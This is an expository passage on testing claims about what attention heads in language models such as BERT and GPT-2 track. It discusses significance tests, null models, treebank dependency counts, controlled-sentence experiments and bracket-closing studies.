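$$\beta = \frac{\text{average weight on the tokens in the sieve}}{\text{average weight on all the tokens in the text}}$$

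In the invented encoder map from the first section, "chased" gives "dog" a weight of 0.61. With six words, the average weight is 1/6, so the score is 0.61 divided by 1/6, or about 3.7. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 1.

They computed the scores on 1,000 texts per task and assigned a head the role only if its mean score was significantly above 3. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{1000}}$$

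where $\bar\beta$ is the mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation. Earlier studies had usually relied on averages alone. Pande and colleagues found that a few extreme texts could lift a head's average above the threshold, and that some of these heads then failed the test.

This is a clear improvement on a single map, but passing the test doesn't establish that a head generally links verbs to subjects. Suppose a head scores 20 in a fifth of the texts and 0.5 in the rest. Its mean is 4.4 and its standard deviation 7.8, so $z$ is 5.7 and it passes, although it gives the subject little attention in 800 of the 1,000 texts. Text length also affects the score. In a text of 30 tokens, a head that gives the subject only 0.15 of its attention scores 4.5. The test also compares the head with a fixed number rather than a rival rule, so a head that follows position can qualify for a grammatical role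 if position and role usually coincide. That may well be one reason why so many of the syntactic heads were also local.

Pande and colleagues do not describe any correction for multiple tests, though 144 heads and nine detailed roles make 1,296 tests per task. This may not have mattered much, since only 1.8% of their p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95.

In a well-known 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to emotion, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent result for a language model, a BERT with random weights that had learned nothing. The model's internal activity still had "significant" correlations with whether a film review was positive.

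The remedy that the paper proposes is to run the whole method on null models as well as on the real one. If there are $B$ null models, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

Comparing a model with copies that have random weights can overturn results that look solid. In the paper, a simple classifier trained to read a review's sentiment from each layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish the result for any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

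For attention heads, the score in this formula should be the best head's score in each model. Every null model then goes through the same search of 144 heads, so the comparison needs no separate correction for that search, even if the heads behave alike. The choice of null still matters, because random weights are too easy to beat when the claim is about sharp attention, as Vig and colleagues found. Balogh likewise found no word-repetition heads in a randomly initialised GPT-2. A comparison with random weights shows that the model learned the behaviour in training, but not which rule the head follows.

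The number of null draws also limits how small a p-value can be. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tests sets of heads in models that process both images and text, comparing each set with 20 random sets from the same layers. A stricter version also matches the random sets for how much attention they give to the image. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to be significant after correction for the study's 12 settings. The paper therefore used 250 draws for two of the settings, which lowers the minimum to 0.004.

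Avoiding even one false positive may be too strict a goal for studies that label hundreds of components. They can instead limit the share of their discoveries that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from a model's internal vectors. It reports 129 discoveries, with a target of at most 10% being false. The same approach could work for a catalogue of attention heads.

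*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from these demands, and browsing maps to find heads A and B is exploratory. To test a caption, the researcher could use the first sentence only to choose a head and write down a rule, then test that one head on new sentences. Because only one head is tested, the result needs no correction for a search through 144 heads. If the new sentences include passives and relative clauses, and the researcher writes down the predicted words beforehand, the previous-word rule can fail too.

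## Counts over parsed sentences

A treebank supplies thousands of sentences that nobody picked to suit a particular head. A researcher can use its annotations to turn a caption such as "verbs attend to their subjects" into a prediction for every sentence and count how often it holds. Much of the evidence that attention heads follow grammar comes from such counts, which several groups made on BERT and its close relatives in 2019 and 2020.

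### How the count works

Clark and colleagues ran their count on the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, with relations labelled under an older scheme called Stanford Dependencies. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and merge the word pieces, so that each attention map links whole words.
2. For each word, keep only the other word that gets the most attention from it. This is the head's prediction.
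3. Compare the prediction with the treebank's annotation.
4. For each relation, work out the share of links that the head predicts correctly.

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write the score as a formula. If $E$ is the set of pairs $(i,j)$ in which word $i$ should attend to word $j$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\{(i,j)\in E : j = \arg\max_k \alpha_{ik}\}|}{|E|}$$

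The numerator counts the pairs in which $j$ gets the largest weight in $i$'s row of the map.

"The tired dog chased the ball" contains five links from a word to the one it depends on grammatically. A head that always attended to the next word would match three of them: "tired" to "dog", "dog" to "chased" and the second "the" to "ball". It would score 100% for adjectival modifiers and subjects, 50% for determiners (words like "the") and 0% for direct objects, despite having no sensitivity to grammar.

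A head's accuracy means little without a positional baseline. For each relation, Clark and colleagues found the fixed distance that fits the most links, then recorded the accuracy of always choosing the word at that distance. Other studies also compare against an untrained model with random weights.

The score ignores how large the top weight is, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count equally if each is the largest in its row. Clark and colleagues also left out the special tokens, so a head could put nearly all its attention on a separator and still be counted as correct based on the remaining weights, although they report that excluding these tokens made no significant difference for most heads. The denominator includes only words that take part in the relation, so a head could score 100% for direct objects while doing something unrelated at every other word.

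### Scores on newspaper text

The table gives some of the results for the smaller BERT. Clark and colleagues number heads by layer and then by position in the layer, so 8-10 is the tenth head of layer 8.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Positional baseline (%) | Lowest possible accuracy where the baseline fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object (dobj) | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
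| Determiner (det) | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Passive auxiliary (auxpass) | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| Nominal subject (nsubj) | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Other auxiliary (aux) | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 34 |
| Adjectival modifier (amod) | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| Noun modifying a noun (nn) | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Even if a head finds every link that the baseline finds, anything it scores above the baseline must come from links at other distances. For direct objects, the head scores 46.8 points above the baseline, which misses 60% of the links, so the head must find at least 78% of the links the baseline misses.

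The results for direct objects and determiners are strong evidence that some heads follow more than position. The evidence is much weaker for subjects and adjectives, the relations in the running example. The best heads beat the baseline by 13 points for subjects and 7.3 for adjectives, and they may find as few as a quarter of the links that the baseline misses. The true share could be much higher, because the heads may miss some links that the baseline finds and make up for them with links that it misses. Settling this would take a separate score for links at unusual distances.

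The direction of attention also matters. In every relation that Clark and colleagues tabulated except objects of prepositions, the better direction was from the dependent to its governor. So in head 8-2 the subject attends to the verb. The caption "the verb attends to its subject" describes the reverse, and since the table reports the better direction, no head in this test can have attended from verb to subject more than 58.5% of the time. Clark and colleagues suggest that attention from dependents does better because each dependent has exactly one governor, while a verb can have several dependents. In "The tired dog chased the ball", for example, a head's largest weight from "chased" can go to "dog" or "ball", but not both.

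A GPT-type model could hardly contain a head like 8-2, because its subjects would usually have to attend forward.

Head 4-10 is the best head for four of the relations in the table. For nouns that modify nouns, like "stock" in "stock market", its accuracy is almost the same as that of a rule that always picks the next word, so that row alone doesn't show whether the head does anything more than attend to the next word. For passive auxiliaries, however, 4-10 scores 82.5% and the rule would score 40.5%. In at least 42% of those cases, the head must have attended to a verb beyond the word right after "was" or "were".

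A head that is the best match for four relations may be following a single rule, such as "attend ahead to the main word of this phrase". Limisiewicz and colleagues found some support for this in a multilingual BERT, where adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners shared some heads. These heads tended to find the main word of a phrase and did not favour any particular part of speech.

Even with a large corpus, researchers must choose which answers to accept. In phrases like "the dog's ball", head 7-6 links the "'s" to the thing owned, whereas the annotation links "dog" to it. Clark and colleagues counted the "'s" as correct, which gave the head 80.5% for possessives against a baseline of 47.7%. They disclosed this choice and considered the mismatch interesting because it suggests that BERT had not copied a human annotation scheme. Their table also lists the ten most common relations plus five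 others on which heads do well, so it isn't a random sample of grammatical relations.

"What Does BERT Look At?" uses a similar count for coreference, the link between expressions that refer to the same thing. It measures how often the main word of an expression attends most to that of an earlier expression with the same referent. Head 5-4 succeeded 65% of the time. Always choosing the nearest candidate scored 27%, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and a simple rule-based system 69%. For pronouns alone, the head scored 64%. This is much better evidence that a head tracks coreference than the attention map for "its" in the first transformer paper, though it concerns a different model.

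### Larger models and whole trees

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, made a similar count on the larger BERT and on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more data. They used English PUD, a treebank from the Universal Dependencies project, and ignored direction, so a link between a verb and its subject counted whichever of the two words attended to the other. The table shows the highest score among the 384 heads for each relation, in per cent.

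| | Subject | Object | Adjectival modifier | Determiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | 60.7 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 96.3 |
| RoBERTa | 50.2 | 69.3 | 79.3 | 74.4 |
| Positional baseline | 40.4 | 40.5 | 78.7 | 56.7 |
| Untrained BERT | 16.8 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 12.6 |

BERT's results resemble those of Clark and colleagues, with large gains for objects and determiners and a small one for adjectives. The gain for subjects is somewhat larger, at 20 points. The untrained model again did poorly, outscoring the positional baseline on only one of the study's 15 relations, adverbial clauses.

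RoBERTa scored lower than the uncased BERT on 14 of the 15 relations, although it does better on many language tasks. A low score for the best single head doesn't show that a model handles the relation badly, because the model may handle it with several heads together or in some other way.

Htut and colleagues also asked whether any single head contains the structure of a whole sentence. They treated a head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links between words, then used a standard algorithm to find the strongest set of links that joins all the words into a tree, starting from the correct root. The trees were mostly better than a baseline that links each word to the next, but only slightly, and the baseline was not given the correct root.

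Raganato and Tiedemann had reached a similar result in 2018 with translation models. Limisiewicz and colleagues report that the best head in those models recovered 38.9% of links, compared with 35.5% for a baseline that links each word to the next. The same method gave 37.2% on the smaller BERT. Clark and colleagues' best single head found 34.5% of all links in their newspaper text, against a baseline of 26.3%.

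Combining heads gives better results than using one alone. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict each word's governor from the attention weights of all 144 heads and pretrained word vectors, and it found 77% of governors. Accuracy fell to 30% when they replaced BERT's attention with that of a model whose weights were mostly random. But a classifier that used only the word vectors and the distance between words reached 58%, so attention adds 19 points over that baseline, rather than the 47 it adds over the mostly random model. The classifier also learned from annotated sentences how to combine the heads. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that the maps jointly contain information about grammar, but it doesn't support a caption about any single map.

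### Twenty-seven clausal subjects

Some of the differences in these tables depend on very few sentences. A clausal subject (csubj) is a clause that acts as the subject, like "railing against trade" in "railing against trade makes sense". Htut and colleagues reported these accuracies for it:

| Model or baseline | Accuracy (%) | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 55.6 | 15/27 |
| BERT (uncased) | 48.1 | 13/27 |
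| BERT trained further on CoLA | 51.9 | 14/27 |
| BERT trained further on MNLI | 63.0 | 17/27 |
| RoBERTa | 44.4 | 12/27 |
| Positional baseline | 25.9 | 7/27 |
| Untrained BERT | 22.2 | 6/27 |

Every score matches a multiple of 1/27 after rounding, and no smaller denominator fits them all, which suggests that the scores were computed over 27 examples. Universal Dependencies confirms this, listing 27 clausal subjects in the current release of English PUD and another three in passive clauses under a separate label.

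The CoLA dataset tests whether sentences are grammatical, and MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. Htut and colleagues noted that the MNLI model beat both the uncased BERT and the CoLA model by more than 5 points on clausal subjects and adverbial clauses, and suggested that training on a task about meaning encourages attention over longer distances. For clausal subjects, however, the MNLI model leads the uncased BERT by four sentences and the cased BERT by two.

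A fair test uses only the sentences that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For the MNLI model and the uncased BERT, there must be at least four. If there are exactly four and the MNLI model gets them all right, the probability of a split at least that uneven is $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$ when the models are equally good. Any more disagreements would make the result even less significant. The suggestion about longer distances therefore depends on adverbial clauses, where the score rose from 26.6% to 34.5%.

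With fewer examples, luck also accounts for more of the best head's score. Suppose each of the 384 heads would find 40% of clausal subjects in unlimited text, and their errors are independent. The best head would then score about 68% on average on 27 examples, but about 44% on 1,392, the number of ordinary nominal subjects that Universal Dependencies lists for the same treebank.

These figures are only a rough guide to real heads, but they suggest that selection adds little to the scores for common relations, though it could account for a large part of a score like 63%. Selection raises the positional baseline much less, because there are only a few plausible distances to choose from.

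Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this inflation by choosing heads of the smaller BERT on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and scoring them on English PUD. The best single heads still beat the baselines for common relations, scoring 84.9% against 39.2% for objects attending to their verbs, 95.2% against 56.5% for determiners, and 90.6% against 78.3% for adjectives. For clausal subjects, the better direction scored 31.0% against a baseline of 20.0%, a difference of about three sentences.

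Their study also reports attention between subjects and verbs in both directions. In the best head for each direction, subjects attended to their verbs 56.2% of the time, and verbs attended to their subjects 62.7% of the time, against a baseline of 45.8%. Of these counts on BERT, the second result comes closest to the caption of the running example. It supports a modest tendency in one head, which misses more than a third of subjects.

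However, these figures use a modified annotation scheme. Limisiewicz and colleagues had noticed in the attention maps that BERT seemed to depart regularly from the standard scheme, so they modified it. In "cat is an animal", for example, they made "cat" depend on "is" rather than on "animal". Scoring BERT on the modified scheme favours the model, but they also published results for the original one. The change raised the positional baseline for subjects from 24.6% to 45.8% and lowered the score of a group of four heads on clausal subjects from 58.6% to 24.1%. Htut and colleagues' baseline for subjects in the same treebank was 40.4%, so a score from one study shouldn't be compared with a baseline from another.

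### One relation in several heads

Limisiewicz and colleagues observed that a head often covers only part of a relation, so the tables, which list one head for each relation, can overstate how much that head covers. In the smaller BERT, head 9 of layer 3 linked adjectives with nouns up to two positions away, while head 10 of layer 7 linked those farther apart, such as "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". They reported a similar division between two heads for objects.

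If the layer and head numbers start at 0, as is common in programming, the short-range adjective head is head 4-10, the same one that was best in Clark and colleagues' table. Its short range would be consistent with its small lead over the next-word rule.

Their evidence for the split by distance is itself a set of attention maps of one sentence, but they supported the broader claim that heads share relations with measurements. When they averaged the attention maps of up to four heads per relation, again chosen on separate sentences, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 76.0% for verbs attending to their subjects, but only from 90.6% to 93.8% for adjectives attending to their nouns. Whole trees improved most. Using 48 different heads, the method recovered 52.0% of links, though it attached the correct label to only 21.7%.

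A caption such as "this is the subject head" can therefore mislead, because the head may cover only some subjects and other heads may cover the rest.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked for heads that track meaning rather than grammar. They used FrameNet, a database of typical situations and the roles in them, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a sale. To keep position from explaining the result, they excluded sentences whose linked words were less than two tokens apart. They also excluded sentences longer than 12 tokens, leaving 473 sentences.

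For each head, Kovaleva and colleagues took the highest weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged it over all the sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both gave a high weight to attention from "agitated" to "he". They called this "limited evidence", which may overstate it. They noted that both averages exceeded the 99th percentile for all heads. If that percentile refers to the 144 averages, it usually falls between the second and third highest, so exactly two heads will exceed it whatever the data (unless there are ties).

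Kovaleva and colleagues failed to find heads that link verbs with subjects. Their candidates turned out to be heads that attend to the previous or next token. They attributed this to English word order, which made it difficult to tell whether a head attended by syntax or by position. They had no positional baseline to subtract, so it is unsurprising that their search found such heads.

### What an average hides

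Accuracy on subjects is averaged over all the subjects in a corpus, so common constructions dominate it. In English PUD, the 239 passive subjects are an average of 3.9 words from the word they depend on, compared with 2.9 words for the 1,392 other nominal subjects.

Suppose one head finds 70% of the ordinary subjects but only 10% of the passive ones, and another finds 61% of each. A score that combines the two types is 61% for both heads, although the first misses 90% of the passive subjects. Rarer constructions affect the total even less. Only 53 of the ordinary subjects come after the word they depend on, so a head that missed all of them would lose less than 4 points.

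The choice of text limits which constructions appear. The Wall Street Journal presumably contains few commands or questions, so a score based on it is a poor guide to how a head handles "Now chase the dog", and a worse one to how it handles computer code. The labels also don't mark animacy, so a head that attended only to animate subjects would just get a lower score for subjects in general.

Researchers could learn more from the same treebanks by reporting accuracy separately for passives, relative clauses, questions and subjects at unusual distances, with the number of examples in each group. The rarest constructions would have too few examples to conclude much, as is already the case for clausal subjects.

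### GPT-type models and recent work

The count needs some changes for models in which words can't attend forward. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted it to GPT-2 and to three models from the Pythia family, the largest with 410 million parameters. In such models, the only possible attention weight between two words is from the later word to the earlier one, and they treated that weight as a link between the two regardless of which was the governor.

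The tenth word in a text divides its attention among ten words, for an average of 0.1 each, whereas a word near the end of a 1,024-token text divides it among about a thousand. The method compares weights from both, but Aoyama and Wilcox found that correcting for the imbalance made little difference. They then averaged the scores of the best heads for all relations to find when in training heads begin to specialise. The method chooses and scores each head on the same links, which inflates this average, but that matters less for finding a sudden rise.

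For verbs and subjects, Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, used four heads that Ryu and Lewis had identified in GPT-2 small in 2021. To qualify, a head had to give its largest weight from the verb to the subject at least 10% more often than predicted by a positional baseline that always chooses the word just before the verb. This test measures attention from verb to subject, as the running example claims, and makes the comparison with position part of the definition. A head can still pass while missing many subjects.

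There seems to be no published count of this kind, with a score for each relation and a positional baseline, for the large language models of 2025 and 2026, partly because research on grammar in language models still concentrates on older models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers that had appeared by July 2025. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%.

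The method is still in use. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) applies it to small BERT models trained from scratch on datasets of different sizes. Scores for the four most frequent relations, including nominal subjects, rise at about the same dataset size. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) applies a version of it to GPT-2-type models, limited to relations that involve words such as "the" and "of".

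The closest equivalent for a 2025 model is in *Prometheus Mind* (2026), which lists heads of Qwen3-4B as selective for verbs, objects or subjects. A head qualifies as a verb head if it gives verbs more attention on average than it gives other words. This criterion measures which words receive attention, regardless of where the attention comes from, so a head could meet it without linking any verb to its own subject.

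*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) nevertheless describes heads for specific grammatical relations as "amply shown" in large language models. Four of the five studies it cites for this date from 2018 or 2019, when the models studied were BERT, RoBERTa and early translation systems.

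## Tests with controlled sentences

In many treebank sentences, the rival rules for a head still predict the same attention pattern. To find out which rule the head follows, a researcher can write sentences for which the rules predict different patterns, as in the hand-made table of sentence types for head A.

### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled test uses sets of sentences written to differ in only one property, such as animacy, number, word order, distance or how well a noun suits the verb. Any difference in the head's attention within a set must then come from that property, or from something that changed along with it. Psychologists use the same method to study how people read.

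"The dog near the ball moved" and "The ball near the dog moved" use the same words but have different subjects. In the row for "moved", a head that tracks the subject attends to "dog" in the first sentence and "ball" in the second. A head that tracks the animate noun attends to "dog" in both, and one that tracks the nearest noun attends to "ball" in the first and "dog" in the second.

A real head may respond to several properties at once. Researchers separate their effects by testing sentences with every combination of those properties. The table shows the combinations for the animacy of the two nouns, with invented attention weights from "moved" to the subject.

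| Subject | Other noun | Sentence | Weight on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | Inanimate | The dog near the ball moved | 0.60 |
| Animate | Animate | The dog near the cat moved | 0.45 |
| Inanimate | Inanimate | The ball near the box moved | 0.40 |
| Inanimate | Animate | The ball near the dog moved | 0.20 |

Animate subjects get an average attention weight of 0.525 and inanimate ones 0.30, a difference of 0.225. An animate second noun lowers the subject's average from 0.50 to 0.325, since the two nouns draw on the same total. A head that followed grammar alone would give the subject the same weight in all four sentences, but so would a head that always attended a fixed number of words back. Changing the word order, as in "Near the ball the dog moved", would distinguish the two.

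Researchers use many sets of sentences with different nouns and verbs, because "dog" and "ball" differ in more than animacy. For example, a dog is more likely to move by itself, and one of the words may be more common.

### Plates, letters and a butler

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Ryu, 2023) is the closest published test of the claim about verbs and their subjects. It examined the 144 heads of GPT-2 small using 32 sets of sentences from a 2018 reading experiment by Cunnings and Sturt. Each set has four versions. In one set, the first version contains the words "the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered", and the others replace "plate" with "letter", "cup" with "tie", or both. Of these four objects, only the plate and the cup can shatter.

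For each head, Ryu compared the attention from "shattered" to "plate" with the attention from "shattered" to "letter" in the matching sentence. The head's score is the share of comparisons in which the plausible noun gets more:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of comparisons in which } \alpha_{\text{verb, plausible}} > \alpha_{\text{verb, implausible}}}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

Guessing would give 50%. Ryu computed a second score in the same way for "cup" and "tie", and selected the heads that scored above 70% on both, a cut-off chosen "at my discretion". Ryu reports 18 such heads, but the printed list has 19. The heads range from the first layer to the eleventh, and two reached 95%.

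Luck can't explain this many. A head with a 50% chance of success on each of 32 sets would exceed 70% about 1% of the time, and would do so for both kinds of noun about once in 10,000 tries. Position can't explain it either, because "plate" and "letter" are in the same place in the sentence.

Because the verb is the same in all four versions, the test can't distinguish a head that responds to the match between noun and verb from one that attends more to words like "plate" than to words like "letter" whatever the verb. Such a preference would have to match plausibility in most of the sets, which makes it less likely. A second verb that reversed the answer, such as "posted", would have separated the two explanations.

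The study also doesn't test the caption "the verb attends to its animate subject", because "plate" is the object of "shattered". (Ryu mostly calls it the verb's "syntactic dependent", but in one place its subject.) The subject, "butler", is animate in every version of the set, and the score never includes the attention it receives. The selected heads also had to give more attention to "cup" than to "tie", although neither noun depends on the verb. Ryu concluded that the heads respond to plausible pairs of words whether or not grammar connects them. If so, a heavy line from "shattered" to "plate" in one of these heads would be weak evidence that it is an object head.

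Like the treebank counts, the accuracy score doesn't measure how large the weights are, so a head that gave "plate" a weight of 0.03 and "letter" a weight of 0.02 would be counted as correct on that comparison.

In all the sentences, the object comes first and a relative clause follows. Ryu did not test whether the same heads attend more to the plausible noun in other constructions, such as "The plate was shattered by the butler". The result therefore can't support a claim about verbs in general.

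Ryu then removed heads and measured the effect on the model's predictions using surprisal, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to a word. One extra bit means the word is half as probable. The table shows how many bits an implausible noun added to the verb's surprisal.

| Heads removed | Implausible object | Implausible other noun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 1.57 (p = 0.06) |
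| The selected heads | 0.77 (p = 0.15) | 0.71 (p = 0.19) |
| 18 random heads (average of 100 draws) | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Head 10 of layer 0 only | 1.29 | 1.40 |

Results given without a p-value are significant at the usual threshold. In the intact model, replacing "plate" with "letter" made "shattered" about 28 times less probable. Removing the selected heads reduced this factor to 1.7, while removing random heads reduced it to about 5.

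Most of the drop for objects comes from one of the selected heads, which weakens the evidence that these heads together give GPT-2 its sense of plausibility. Removing head 10 of layer 0 alone lowered the effect by 3.5 of the 4.0 bits. This head's accuracy had been unremarkable, and removing it made the model's predictions worse everywhere. On a fairy tale by Hans Christian Andersen, average surprisal rose from 5.47 to 7.27 bits per token, whereas for 95% of the heads, removing a single head changed it by less than 0.1. Ryu concluded that head 10 contributes to prediction in general and isn't specialised for plausibility.

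The same head makes the comparison with random removals less fair, since a random draw of 18 heads from 144 would include it only about one time in eight. A better control would remove all the selected heads except this one. For the other noun ("cup" or "tie"), the effect shrank gradually as Ryu removed the selected heads one by one, so several heads seem to contribute to it.

### Agreement with a distracting noun

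English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, so number is another property researchers can vary. People tend to read "are" faster in "The key to the cabinets are rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet are rusty", though both sentences are ungrammatical. The plural "cabinets" acts as a distractor because it matches the verb in number, even though the subject is "key".

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2's surprisal at the verb predicts this effect. They also looked at attention from the verb in a head that links verbs to their subjects. To measure how widely the head spread its attention, they used entropy:

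$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log_2 \alpha_{ij}$$

If all the weight from the verb goes to one word, the entropy is 0. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 between two nouns gives 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. The head's attention was more spread out when the distractor matched in number.

A head that followed only the grammatical link would not respond to the number of an unrelated noun. So even a head chosen for linking verbs to subjects seems to use number as a cue, and a noun that matches the verb in number but is not its subject can draw away some of the head's attention. Entropy does not show which noun gained attention, because a row with 0.9 on the subject can have the same entropy as one with 0.9 on the distractor.

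For reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", matching distractors had little or no effect on attention. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) has since adapted the entropy measure to BERT-type models in several languages.

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, had earlier put a similar question to the smaller BERT, with 10,000 computer-generated sentences for each condition. They added up the attention between the verb and each candidate noun phrase, averaged it over the 12 heads of a layer, and computed a "confusion score":

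$$\text{confusion} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{attention on the subject}}{\text{attention on the subject and the distractor}}$$

The score is 0 if the subject gets all the attention and 1 if the two share it equally. The last column of the table shows the subject's share that would produce each average score.

| Example | Distractor in | Number | Confusion | Subject's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | Prepositional phrase | Matches | 0.97 | 51% |
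| the cat near the dogs does sleep | Prepositional phrase | Differs | 0.93 | 52% |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | Relative clause | Matches | 0.85 | 55% |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | Relative clause | Differs | 0.81 | 57% |

The subject gets only slightly more attention than the distractor, but the differences follow grammar rather than distance. In the relative clause sentences, the subject gets more attention even though it is further from the verb. The effect of grammatical number is very small, and its p-value is tiny because the study had so many sentences.

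These averages are a poor guide to any single head. In all four examples the distractor comes immediately before "does", so heads that attend to the previous word pull the average towards the distractor. One head that always attended to the subject would do little to offset eleven that didn't. Averaging over layers also hides a trend. Lin and colleagues fitted a line to the scores and found that confusion fell by about 0.06 with each layer, so the upper layers favour the subject more than the table's averages indicate.

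They also tested reflexives. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" can't grammatically refer to the prince, yet the confusion score was 0.99. Replacing "prince" with "princess" lowered it to 0.89, a larger effect than number had on verbs. Ryu and Lewis found little or no effect on reflexives, but they tested number in GPT-2 rather than gender in averages over BERT's heads, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

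In another experiment from the same study, Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the subject noun from BERT's internal vectors. They trained it only on sentences like "the bee can sting", where the subject is the first noun, and tested it on sentences where it isn't. On sentences like "the queen bee can sting", the classifier was nearly perfect when it used the later layers of the smaller BERT. On sentences like "the queen's bee can sting", it did poorly, perhaps because "'s" can also stand for "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject. The classifier used vectors rather than attention weights, but the experiment shows how much results can depend on the construction tested. Someone who had tested only compound nouns would have reported that BERT represents subjects almost perfectly.

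### When a peanut is animate

In the dog and ball sentences, animacy is a fixed property of a word, but in a story it can depend on context. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families on stories in which objects behave like people, such as a peanut in love, a weeping oar consoled by a nurse, and a diamond that likes to sing. The stories came from experiments on how human brains respond to odd words.

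At first mention, the models' surprisal was much higher for "oar" than for "sailor". By the third mention, the two were similar, though the difference remained significant for most of the models. Hanna and colleagues noted that the models might have been copying a repeated word, as induction heads do, without treating the oar as animate.

The story of the diamond avoids this problem because it ends with an adjective that has not appeared before. After the story, the models gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable" as a description of the diamond. The larger models did so in more than 90% of the 60 stories of this kind. Given only "The diamond was quite", the models gave "valuable" the higher probability.

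Hanna and colleagues wrote 10,000 short openings such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared each model's next-word predictions after these openings with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after the same words about a person. Adding the single verb "spoke" moved the predictions towards those for a person.

The study mainly examined model behaviour. The researchers did not measure attention weights, and they wrote that their method allows no conclusions about how the models produce that behaviour. They also warned that a model might respond to the surrounding words and ignore the object itself.

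The results still matter for testing a caption about animate subjects. A test that takes animacy from a list of nouns would count attention to the weeping oar as attention to an inanimate noun, which is wrong for that story. The stories also suggest keeping the noun the same and changing only the context, which is a better comparison than dogs with balls. A researcher could compare the row for "began" in "The telephone sighed and began" with the same row in "The telephone cracked and began". "Telephone" is in the same place both times, so any extra attention the head gives that word regardless of context cancels out. The new verb might still draw attention away from the noun, so the test would need many verbs.

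### Brackets and quotation marks

Code allows tighter control than English because there is exactly one right answer. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven models close brackets. Each prompt is an unfinished line of code that prints a number, with functions nested around the number so that the line needs one, two, three or four closing brackets. All seven models have a separate token for each of these endings, which makes four sub-tasks that differ only in nesting depth.

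Rai and colleagues scored each head's output rather than its attention pattern. They converted the output into scores for the four endings, and counted the head as correct on a prompt if the right ending scored highest. A head was considered accurate on a sub-task if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts. The table shows how many heads were accurate on exactly one, two, three or four sub-tasks.

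| Model | Heads in total | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 169 heads were accurate on at least one sub-task, but only 24 (14%) were accurate on a second. Someone who tested these models only on lines that need two brackets would find many heads that seemed to close brackets correctly, but most of those heads would fail on lines that need one or three.

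Many of the 145 heads that passed a single sub-task may not be responding to the nesting. A head that favours the token with two brackets whatever the prompt scores 100% on one sub-task and 0% on the other three. Rai and colleagues describe most of the heads as specialised, but they found none with high precision, meaning none that promotes an ending only where it is correct.

The exception is head 0 of layer 30 in CodeLlama, which was right almost every time on all four sub-tasks. The full model averaged 96%. Rai and colleagues report that this head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. But none of their prompts contains a bracket that has already been closed, so the first function with an open bracket is always the first function. The results therefore can't show whether the head picks out open brackets or simply attends to the first function name.

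In August 2026, a researcher working alone posted an account of a small transformer with 24 heads that reads text one character at a time and was trained on Nietzsche's writings. One head's weights suggested that it copies characters, and it copied quotation marks most strongly. Since quotation marks come in pairs, the researcher suspected that the head had learned to close quotations.

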